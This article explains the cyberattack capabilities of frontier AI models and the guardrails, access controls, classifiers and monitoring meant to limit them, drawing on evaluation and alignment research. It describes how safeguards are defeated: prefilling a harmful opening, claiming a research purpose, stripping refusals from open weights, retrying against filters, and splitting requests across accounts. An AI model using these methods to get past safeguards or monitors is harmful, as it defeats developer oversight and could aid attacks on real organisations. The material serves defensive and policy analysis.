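# Access controls and superficial guardrails on AI models capable of cyberattack

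## Cyber-capable AI models and the controls on their use

An AI model is cyber-capable if it can do substantial parts of a cyberattack, such as finding a flaw in a program or using that flaw to break into a network. The best-known ones are general-purpose systems that also write software and answer everyday questions. Their developers try to limit misuse with two kinds of safeguards, guardrails and access controls. A guardrail acts on the content of requests and answers, so that the model declines a harmful request or a separate filter blocks it. An access control determines who may use a model, which version they get and under what conditions. People in the field disagree about how much either kind can do against a determined attacker, and about how much they hinder honest security workers, who want the same help from the same models.

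### Vulnerabilities, exploits and intrusions

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner did not mean to allow, such as read private files or skip a login. An exploit is the code or series of actions that uses the flaw. Software makers fix vulnerabilities by issuing patches. A vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

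In a penetration test, an organisation pays specialists to attack its own systems and report what they managed to break. The client and testers agree beforehand which systems may be attacked. Without that agreement, the same work is a crime, and this causes much of the difficulty in guarding AI models in this field.

Security professionals call the sequence of steps in a serious intrusion a kill chain. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides it into seven stages. The attacker studies the target, gains a first entry, and secures that access. The attacker then collects passwords or other credentials, uses them to reach accounts with greater privileges, and moves from machine to machine. In the last stage, the attacker achieves the goal of the intrusion, typically control of the domain, the system that manages accounts and permissions across the organisation.

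The length of the chain matters when judging AI models. A model that got each of 32 steps right 95% of the time, and could not retry, would finish the chain in only about one attempt in five. Real attackers can retry failed steps, but each retry gives someone another chance to notice.

### What the models can do

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI grades the tasks by the human experience they require, and its top grade, "expert", means ten years or more. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

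OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon followed. It scored 71.4% on expert tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to AISI results reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That gap is within the margin of error and smaller than the difference between AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview, so it is not a sound basis for ranking the two models. Both scored well above the next models, GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%).

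To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

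Published figures for GPT-5.5 on this range differ because they come from different rounds of testing. GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts in the first round, which The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covered. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives 3 of 10 in later testing. The same post has results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around an industrial control system.

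| Model and round | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | not solved | AISI |
| GPT-5.5, first round | 2 of 10 | not solved | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | no completion reported | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | AISI |

None of these networks had active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. It also started with network access, so it did not have to break in. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but that it was unclear whether it could attack well-defended ones. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which used a separate set of open test networks, similarly concluded that current systems were "not yet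 reliable end-to-end attackers", even though they completed a fair share of realistic tasks.

AISI capped each range attempt at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising at the cap, so the cap probably made the scores understate the models' abilities.

Models' cyber capabilities have also advanced since the spring. AISI tracks the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded that trend. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed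 run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

It is unclear how far this result carries over to real companies. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one of Windows' own defences for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. On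 balance, network weakness is now a much less serious caveat than it was, but the absence of defenders remains an important one.

AISI tested the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure the models' underlying capabilities. How much of those capabilities an ordinary customer can use depends on how well the safeguards work.

### Why a request does not reveal its purpose

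Cyber capability is dual use, meaning useful to attackers and defenders alike. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, notes that identifying a vulnerability allows an attacker to exploit it or a defender to patch it. For example, a penetration tester might give a model a piece of server software and ask for a working demonstration that an outsider could take control of it, in order to convince a client. The programmer who maintains the software could type the same request to check a repair, and a thief could type it to steal.

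Legitimate security work differs from an attack in having authorization, the permission of the system's owner. That permission is given in a contract or job description, outside the conversation, so the model has no way to check a user's claim to have it, and an attacker can make the same claim just as easily. Context sometimes helps, for instance when the code plainly belongs to the user's own project, but an attacker can supply context too.

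Requests on other dangerous subjects are easier to refuse. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need to make a nerve agent, so a developer can refuse nearly every such request while turning away few honest users. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) argues that protection against chemical and biological weapons will largely have to happen in the physical world, for example by restricting the ingredients. A cyberattack needs no such ingredients. An attacker can often reach the target over the internet, and can copy a working exploit for free.

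If models refused all cyber requests, defenders would lose considerable help. Rescorla cites Mozilla's report that Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. AISI spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration errors, and found and fixed several real ones. Neither case settles whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall. Rescorla notes that Mozilla had early access to the model, and he expects that in many other cases attackers with similar tools will find the same flaws before patches reach users.

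### Guardrails, access controls and where a model runs

Developers build guardrails in two main ways. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. Both rely on the content of the exchange, so neither can directly verify whether a user is authorized to do the work. A guardrail is superficial if it stops a capability from showing in ordinary use but leaves it intact in the model, where anyone who bypasses the guardrail can use it.

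Access controls restrict use according to which person or organisation is asking. A developer can check who a customer is, give only some customers access to the more capable version, and withdraw that access later. These checks come closer to establishing authorization but don't fully establish it, because a customer can prove they are a professional penetration tester without showing that today's target has agreed to a test.

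The two leading models of spring 2026 scored similarly but were protected very differently. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public with guardrails, while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Decoder reported that AISI needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting GPT-5.5 that gets past its guardrails on a wide range of harmful requests. That makes the same article's suggestion look weak that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution because the scores were similar.

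These safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a partner, and users reach it through an account. The developer can watch for misuse, ban an account, improve a classifier or withdraw the model altogether. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that make up the trained system. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that after release, the developer can no longer monitor or ban users everywhere the model runs, or recall the copies. The released model keeps its refusal training, but people who have the parameters can often reverse it easily. When AISI tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, safeguards hardly hindered its work.

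Rescorla concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, and that guardrails on hosted models can at best push such users towards open-weight models, which are slightly worse and which attackers must run on their own computers. The strength of this argument depends on how far open-weight models lag at a given time. AISI put the two open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones, but warned that this estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. As long as they have not, safeguards on the best hosted models restrict access to capabilities that attackers cannot get by downloading a model.

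### Who would misuse a model, and what they would gain

The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with a model than with other available tools. The uplift from the same model can vary widely from person to person.

Novices gain skill from cyber-capable AI models. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, first gave people chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to work on a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's models act on a computer by themselves, then solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, on instructions that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. The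 models had both improved and gone from advising a person to doing the work, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes, though this hardly matters to a would-be attacker. The challenges were passive targets, so the study supports little beyond a claim about unpatched and unmonitored systems.

Criminal groups already have some skill, so AI mainly helps them carry out more attacks. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. They may not need new kinds of attack. According to NCSC findings in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents among large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, a phishing message, misuse of a valid account,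 or a remote-access service. A model that cheaply searched thousands of organisations for such openings would help a gang even if it never discovered a zero-day. Attackers also appear to be using AI more. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though the increase could reflect better reporting rather than more attacks.

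States have expert staff, money and time, so a model adds less to their skill than to that of other attackers. It could still let the same experts run more operations at once and find zero-days faster. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on UK infrastructure in the next two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. A state can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no developer can see how it is used. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' own risk policies mostly set their thresholds by how much a model helps people with little skill, or by its ability to carry out an attack alone, and generally leave out the highly skilled groups that may be able to do the greatest harm.

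## Refusal training and what makes a guardrail superficial

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. That text typically includes source code, technical manuals and public accounts of old software flaws. The resulting model, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives and has little tendency to refuse.

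Refusal training comes afterwards and usually combines two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a written refusal, and adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights) to make those refusals more probable. In preference training, people or another model compare answers to a request, and the developer trains the model to favor the kind they prefer. Researchers call the result an aligned model. Both methods reward the model for what it writes, without checking whether it could still do what it refused to do.

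Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) separates measures that limit what a model can do from measures that shape how it behaves, and refusal training is in the second group. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that pretraining gives a model capabilities almost indiscriminately, that later training mostly brings them out in usable form, and that a capability is extremely hard to remove once it exists. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep cyber capabilities, since customers pay to use the same skills to repair programs.

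Critics call a guardrail superficial for three reasons. The refusal may depend on the first few words of the answer. It may depend on the wording of the request rather than its purpose. Or someone who holds the weights may be able to remove it easily. A model can have one of these weaknesses without the others. For example, a model that can still refuse partway through a long answer could nevertheless comply when the user lies about the purpose of the request.

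### Refusals in the first few words

The best-known evidence on how refusal training affects the opening words of an answer is more than two years old. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and aligned versions of two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, to find where in an answer refusal training had changed the model's behavior.

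They took 330 harmful requests and a harmful answer to each. At each position in an answer, they gave both versions the request and the answer so far, then compared the probabilities the two versions assigned to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(k) = Σ P_aligned(v) × log [ P_aligned(v) / P_base(v) ]

Here k is the position and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two versions make identical predictions, and it grows as the aligned version gives more probability to tokens that were unlikely under the base version.

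The aligned model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens than later. Refusal training had mostly changed how an answer begins, and once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted the next word much as the base model did.

Such a model still passes ordinary safety tests because its first token strongly affects the probability of a whole harmful answer. That probability is the probability of the first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.8 in the base model, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.4. If training cuts the first number to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.0008. A tester who only sends requests and reads replies will find almost no harmful answers. But once the harmful first token is in place, the rest of the answer still follows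 with a probability of 0.8.

Qi and colleagues also tested base models, which have had no refusal training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers start with a stock phrase of refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that an apology is rarely followed by full instructions, so training can produce most of the safe-looking behaviour by teaching only the apology.

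One explanation for this shortcut, from Qi and colleagues, is the training data. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a bad opening for preference training to penalise. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the learning process. After "I cannot", the base model already assigns high probability to further refusal, so it learns little from the later words of a training example. They prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the size of the learning signal at that position is below a constant times √(2ε), which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain.

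Real text is less predictable than the proof assumes. Lyu and colleagues found that probabilities rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5, where the bound permits a large signal. They acknowledge that this supports only a looser version of their assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different cause for the same weakness. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive a learning signal from many parts of the answer, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that more of the usual training won't fix the problem.

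Qi and colleagues proposed training on safety recovery examples, in which the answer starts with up to 100 tokens of harmful content and then switches to a refusal. The text reads oddly, but it teaches the model to stop partway. They further trained the aligned Llama model on 256 such examples, mixed with harmless requests to preserve its usefulness, and tested it against several kinds of attack.

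| Kind of attack | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already 5 tokens into harmful content | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already 40 tokens into harmful content | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Request containing text optimised by computer | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered settings for choosing the next token | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training helped most against attacks that matched its examples, and the model still failed almost one time in five against optimised requests. It also remained vulnerable to further training on harmful material.

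Later research has confirmed that training can reach deeper into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly this suppressed the tokens of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, even though the model keeps writing it. If that holds generally, training needs to link this recognition to behaviour, which should be easier than creating the recognition.

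Lyu and colleagues doubt that training should aim for depth. A model tends to continue in the same vein, which can sustain a harmful passage wherever it begins in an answer, so they want training that teaches a model to recover from any point. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the alignment of current models as shallow, citing Qi and colleagues, who measured models from 2023 and 2024. Its own training method moved the main difference between its aligned and unaligned models from the first tokens to a passage in which the model assesses the request before deciding. The paper is good evidence that shallowness comes from how developers train models, but weaker evidence about how shallow today's best hosted models are.

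### Refusals that follow the wording

Even a refusal that holds throughout an answer can depend on the wrong thing, such as the user's stated reason rather than the technical content requested. The widest recent test of this concerns terrorism. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Adam Hadley reports a pilot by his organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, that graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each model got one attempt at each request, with no follow-up and no jailbreak. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated an explicit wish to cause harm, and with 42% when the stated reason was research and the technical content was the same.

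Some increase is reasonable, since a model that ignored every stated purpose would be of little use to real researchers. But the models could not check this claim, just as they cannot check a claim of authorization.

Another 15% of the answers in the pilot opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied the harmful content. This complicates the 2024 account, in which opening with a refusal nearly always led to a safe answer. A tester who counted apologies would record these answers as successful refusals.

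In cyber, stating a purpose seems to work less well for people who are telling the truth. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an authorised event in which student teams defend networks. Telling the model that the work was authorised did not reliably reduce refusals and may have increased them, perhaps because claims of permission to attack resemble what attackers write. The study and the terrorism pilot used different models and requests, so their rates can't be compared directly, but in both, the model's answers did not reflect whether the user actually had permission.

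*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how harmless and hazardous technical requests share vocabulary and sentence structure. Much of their internal representation is also shared in the model's early and middle layers, and diverges mainly in the deeper ones. Two requests that differ only in purpose can therefore be represented almost identically for much of the model's processing.

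One response is to judge a request by what the answer would let someone do. *CyberDualEval* (2026) takes 430 tasks from vulnerable software projects and splits each into three requests: explain the flaw, produce a proof of concept, and produce an exploit. For an old flaw in the programming language PHP, the explanation describes faulty error handling, and the proof of concept only makes the program crash under a testing tool. A model could help freely with explanations and be stricter about exploits. This would avoid refusing many defenders, but proofs of concept and exploits are hard to separate in practice because public code collections use the two terms inconsistently. The approach also wouldn't help penetration testers, who sometimes need the exploit.

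### Refusals that a holder of the weights can remove

People who hold the weights of an open-weight model can generally remove its refusals at little cost. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, two publicly available models that third parties had altered in this way complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, and according to CTC Sentinel the process is less certain for the largest models. But people who download an already altered model don't need to know how to remove refusals themselves.

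Unlike the provider of a hosted model, the developer then cannot close accounts, read logs or impose a patch on users. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that investigators will struggle to trace an attack to a particular model, since the model's operator can switch off any identifying marks in its output and keep no records.

A model's size gives some protection. Hadley notes that a model of 2.8 trillion parameters is too large to run on home hardware, so most people would have to rent it from a hosting company. That company has accounts and logs, and he suggests that it should check customers who run stripped models at scale. But a state or a well-funded gang could buy the machines, and a hosting company in a permissive country might not check its customers.

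There is evidence of actual misuse, but it doesn't fit this problem closely. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. These are terrorism cases, and the article doesn't tie them to stripped open-weight models, so they show that violent people use AI, but not that removable refusals made the difference. De Gregorio also mentions models built for offensive cyber operations that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025, but their appearance there isn't evidence of how well they worked.

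For some models, removing the guardrails may make little difference. CTC Sentinel cites a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessors tested the hosted version before Moonshot published the weights in July 2026, and its guardrails did not stop it from attempting exploit development.

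Hadley asks developers to try removing their own model's guardrails before release and to publish the results. He knows of no major open-weight release that has included such a test. The request is modest, and the results would at least show buyers and governments which models' refusals can count as safeguards. It is harder to decide what a developer should do if the guardrails come off easily, and Hadley accepts that a highly capable model may then need a controlled release or no release at all.

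### Making models harder to alter

Tamper resistance is how much work someone with the model's weights must do to restore behaviour the developer tried to prevent. Researchers usually measure it in further training steps, each of which is one small update to the parameters.

Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have resisted further training poorly. Unlearning is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model, and circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. In the paper's tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the new training text was harmless, so a customer with no bad intent could disable it by accident.

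O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They removed documents on it from the training data, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In one version they dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In another, during the last phase of training, they used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents and put some of them back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

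The filtered models knew much less of the hazardous biology and did as well as before on unrelated subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what the earlier methods survived. The paper says this is not a very large amount, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more. It describes the difficulty of obtaining good training material as a more promising barrier. The biology and other datasets used in the test reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

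When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage about as well as an unfiltered model could. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied such a passage.

Rathi and Radford refined the method by filtering individual tokens, which lets a model learn from the harmless parts of a document. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. Restoring the lost knowledge took 13 times as much training text as restoring it in a model treated with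 a leading unlearning method. The token-filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions more readily, apparently because it could easily distinguish subjects that were in its training data from those that weren't.

The benefits during pretraining grew with model size, but restoring the knowledge also took a smaller share of the original training effort as models grew. This was true under every method, though the share fell fastest for unlearning. These models are very small by current standards, so it would be risky to read the factor of 7,000 as a forecast for a large one.

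Some developers of specialised biology models already filter their pretraining data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. *DETER* (2026) examines whether developers can use the material that filtering would exclude to suppress a subject repeatedly during pretraining, so that the finished model is harder to teach that subject later.

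### Whether filtering could work for cyber

The main filtering experiments concern biology and medicine, and there are good reasons to doubt that the results would carry over to cyberattack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge in a small part of the training text, and fails on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Some cyber knowledge is of the precise kind, such as the details of a rare attack technique. But finding a new flaw in a program depends on reading code closely and noticing where the programmer's assumptions fail, skills a model can learn from ordinary programming and debugging.

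Even deciding what to remove is difficult. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tested a related method on biology and cyber, marking hazardous text during training instead of deleting it. Its keywords for hazardous cyber text included "mov", "push" and "call", which are basic processor instructions found in nearly every compiled program. The researchers also had to add over 4,000 security documents to the cyber training set as examples of what the model should keep, which they had not needed to do for biology. Harmless and hazardous security knowledge are so similar that, without these examples, the model would tend to refuse both.

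*Frontier Mitigations* raises two general objections to filtering that are especially strong in cybersecurity. Removing all dual-use security knowledge would make a model much less useful to defenders, and a model may rebuild a dangerous ability by combining harmless pieces. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* makes a similar point about commercial cost, giving the example of strong coding ability, which is valuable but can also be misused in attacks.

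The limit that O'Brien and colleagues found with supplied text may be the most serious obstacle. An attacker who wants help with a program can give the model the program, its documentation and any published description of its flaws. Attackers and defenders both normally work this way. The scarcity of good training material would also protect less than it does in biology, because security professionals publish so much of what they know to get flaws fixed.

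A developer might still filter out collections of working attack code and leave general security knowledge in place. That could slow down a novice who relies on the model's memory. It would probably do little against someone who can find the same code online and paste it in, and it would do very little about a model that can work out a new exploit itself.

Filtering may be more useful when the developer hosts the model instead of releasing it. The study of protein models notes that some alternatives to filtering can produce two versions from the same training, one with the dual-use capability for trusted users and one without it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for hosted models, in which the developer filters the training data and then lets trusted users connect the model to a store of the missing knowledge. Under either arrangement, the public version would lack the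 capability rather than just refuse to use it. For cyber, though, someone would first have to show that a model can lose the ability to attack software and still write software well.

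## Filters around the model and what they cost defenders

As long as a hosted model can still attack software, its developer has to control what users get out of it. Anthropic and OpenAI both place classifiers around their models for this purpose. A classifier can catch harmful requests that refusal training misses, and a developer can retrain it after a new kind of attack without retraining the model itself. But classifiers also block honest users, especially those who defend computer systems professionally.

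### The path of a single request

Suppose an engineer gives a model the code of her company's login server and asks it to find flaws that an outsider could use. Before the model answers, an input classifier checks the request. The classifier is typically a much smaller AI system that scores how likely the request is to be harmful. It blocks any request that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more requests from attackers, but also more from engineers like her.

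If the request passes, the model may still refuse because of its training. If it answers, an output classifier checks the answer. This second check is useful because it is often hard to tell from a question what the reply will contain. The reply to the engineer's question might be a remark about weak passwords or a full description of how to take over the server.

Running a large classifier on every message would be slow and expensive, so a developer can use a cheaper one to decide which messages need closer review. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes such a design for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers are tuned for high recall, meaning that they catch nearly all the relevant content but raise many false alarms. A slower reasoning model then compares the flagged content with a detailed list of categories to decide how to respond. The slower model can correct false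 alarms, but it never receives the content that the fast classifiers missed.

When a classifier blocks a request, the developer can pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which it released for general use in June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the user is told about the block and the less capable Opus 4.8 handles the request. The engineer would probably still get a useful list of flaws. An attacker might too, subject to Opus 4.8's own safeguards, so Fable 5's classifiers mainly restrict access to the capabilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

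The developer can review the logs after a conversation ends. This is too late to withhold an answer, but it can reveal a pattern across many requests that each look harmless alone.

### What Claude Fable 5's classifiers block

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026 after suspending it, the company published a four-category list of the cyber requests that the classifiers should and should not block.

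| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development; penetration testing | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
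| Benign use | Debugging; incident response | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Anthropic classified an activity as prohibited if it helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. The company concedes that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, such as evading detection software, but blocks them because they are so common in real attacks.

Penetration testers routinely do work that counts as high-risk dual use. The classifiers can't check whether a user is authorized, so they block a tester with a signed contract as they would an attacker.

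Anthropic treats searches for vulnerabilities differently depending on uplift. If other widely available models could find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help find and fix it. If they couldn't, it wants the classifiers to block the search, in case the discovery reaches an attacker first. The reasoning is sound, but the rule is hard to apply. Nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it, so an input classifier has to guess from the request. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. And the rule keeps defenders from using Fable 5 where it could help them most, on flaws their other tools would miss.

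Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, to avoid letting dangerous ones through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches requests that were unlikely to do harm anyway.

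Anthropic knew that the larger margin would frustrate users but accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. Before the July return, it added a new classifier that flagged even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company says it will keep working to reduce these errors, but it gives no false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the filters wrongly flag one in ten of an ordinary programmer's requests or one in a thousand.

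### Why most blocks fall on harmless requests

If malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate requests. In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious. A narrow filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. A wide filter catches 99.9% and wrongly blocks 10%.

| | Narrow filter | Wide filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests stopped | 990 | 999 |
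| Malicious requests let through | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | 99,900 |
| Share of all blocks that are correct | 4.7% | 1.0% |

The general formula for the last row is:

share correct = p × c / [ p × c + (1 − p) × w ]

Here p is the share of requests that are malicious, c is the share of malicious requests that the filter catches, and w is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. When p is very small, harmless requests dominate the denominator, and improving c from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the result.

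Moving from the narrow filter to the wide one stops nine more malicious requests and blocks 79,920 more harmless ones, or 8,880 for each extra malicious request. The wide filter could still be worth using. If one of the nine requests would have led to an attack on a hospital, preventing it would justify thousands of slightly worse coding answers from Opus 4.8. But the wide filter isn't worth using if the nine attackers can get the same help from another model the same day.

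The average also hides how unevenly the wrong blocks are distributed. If 20,000 of the harmless requests were security work, and half of the narrow filter's wrong blocks fell on them, security workers would lose about half of their requests, while everyone else would lose about 1%. A developer could truthfully report a false-positive rate of 2% for a model that security teams found close to useless.

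Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing the narrow filter, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The chance would be about 10% against the wide filter. The attacker's true odds may be better because people learn from each blocked attempt, though repeated failures also leave a conspicuous record.

### Reviewing the logs

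That record lets a developer judge an account as well as a single request. With the narrow filter, a user who sent 50 malicious requests would get about 50 blocks, while a typical user who sent 50 harmless ones would get one. Malware analysts are the difficult case because they could get blocked almost as often as attackers.

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, describes how OpenAI sorts GPT-5 requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. A company can attach an identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI block one person without cutting off the product's other users.

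OpenAI described its safeguards more broadly in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company combines four layers. It trains the model to behave as intended, restricts the files, tools and networks the model can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors for unusual behaviour so that someone can step in. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or raise an alarm.

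The balance between the layers changes over a model's life. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet trust the model's training. Before employees use a model in their ordinary work, it installs classifiers against cyber and biological misuse, configured as they will be for the public. After release, it relies on the model's training, the classifiers, and later investigations by AI agents and people to find users who are misusing the model. Investigators can combine evidence from several accounts, which a classifier working on one conversation cannot do, so they might notice someone who passed every filter by dividing an attack among five accounts.

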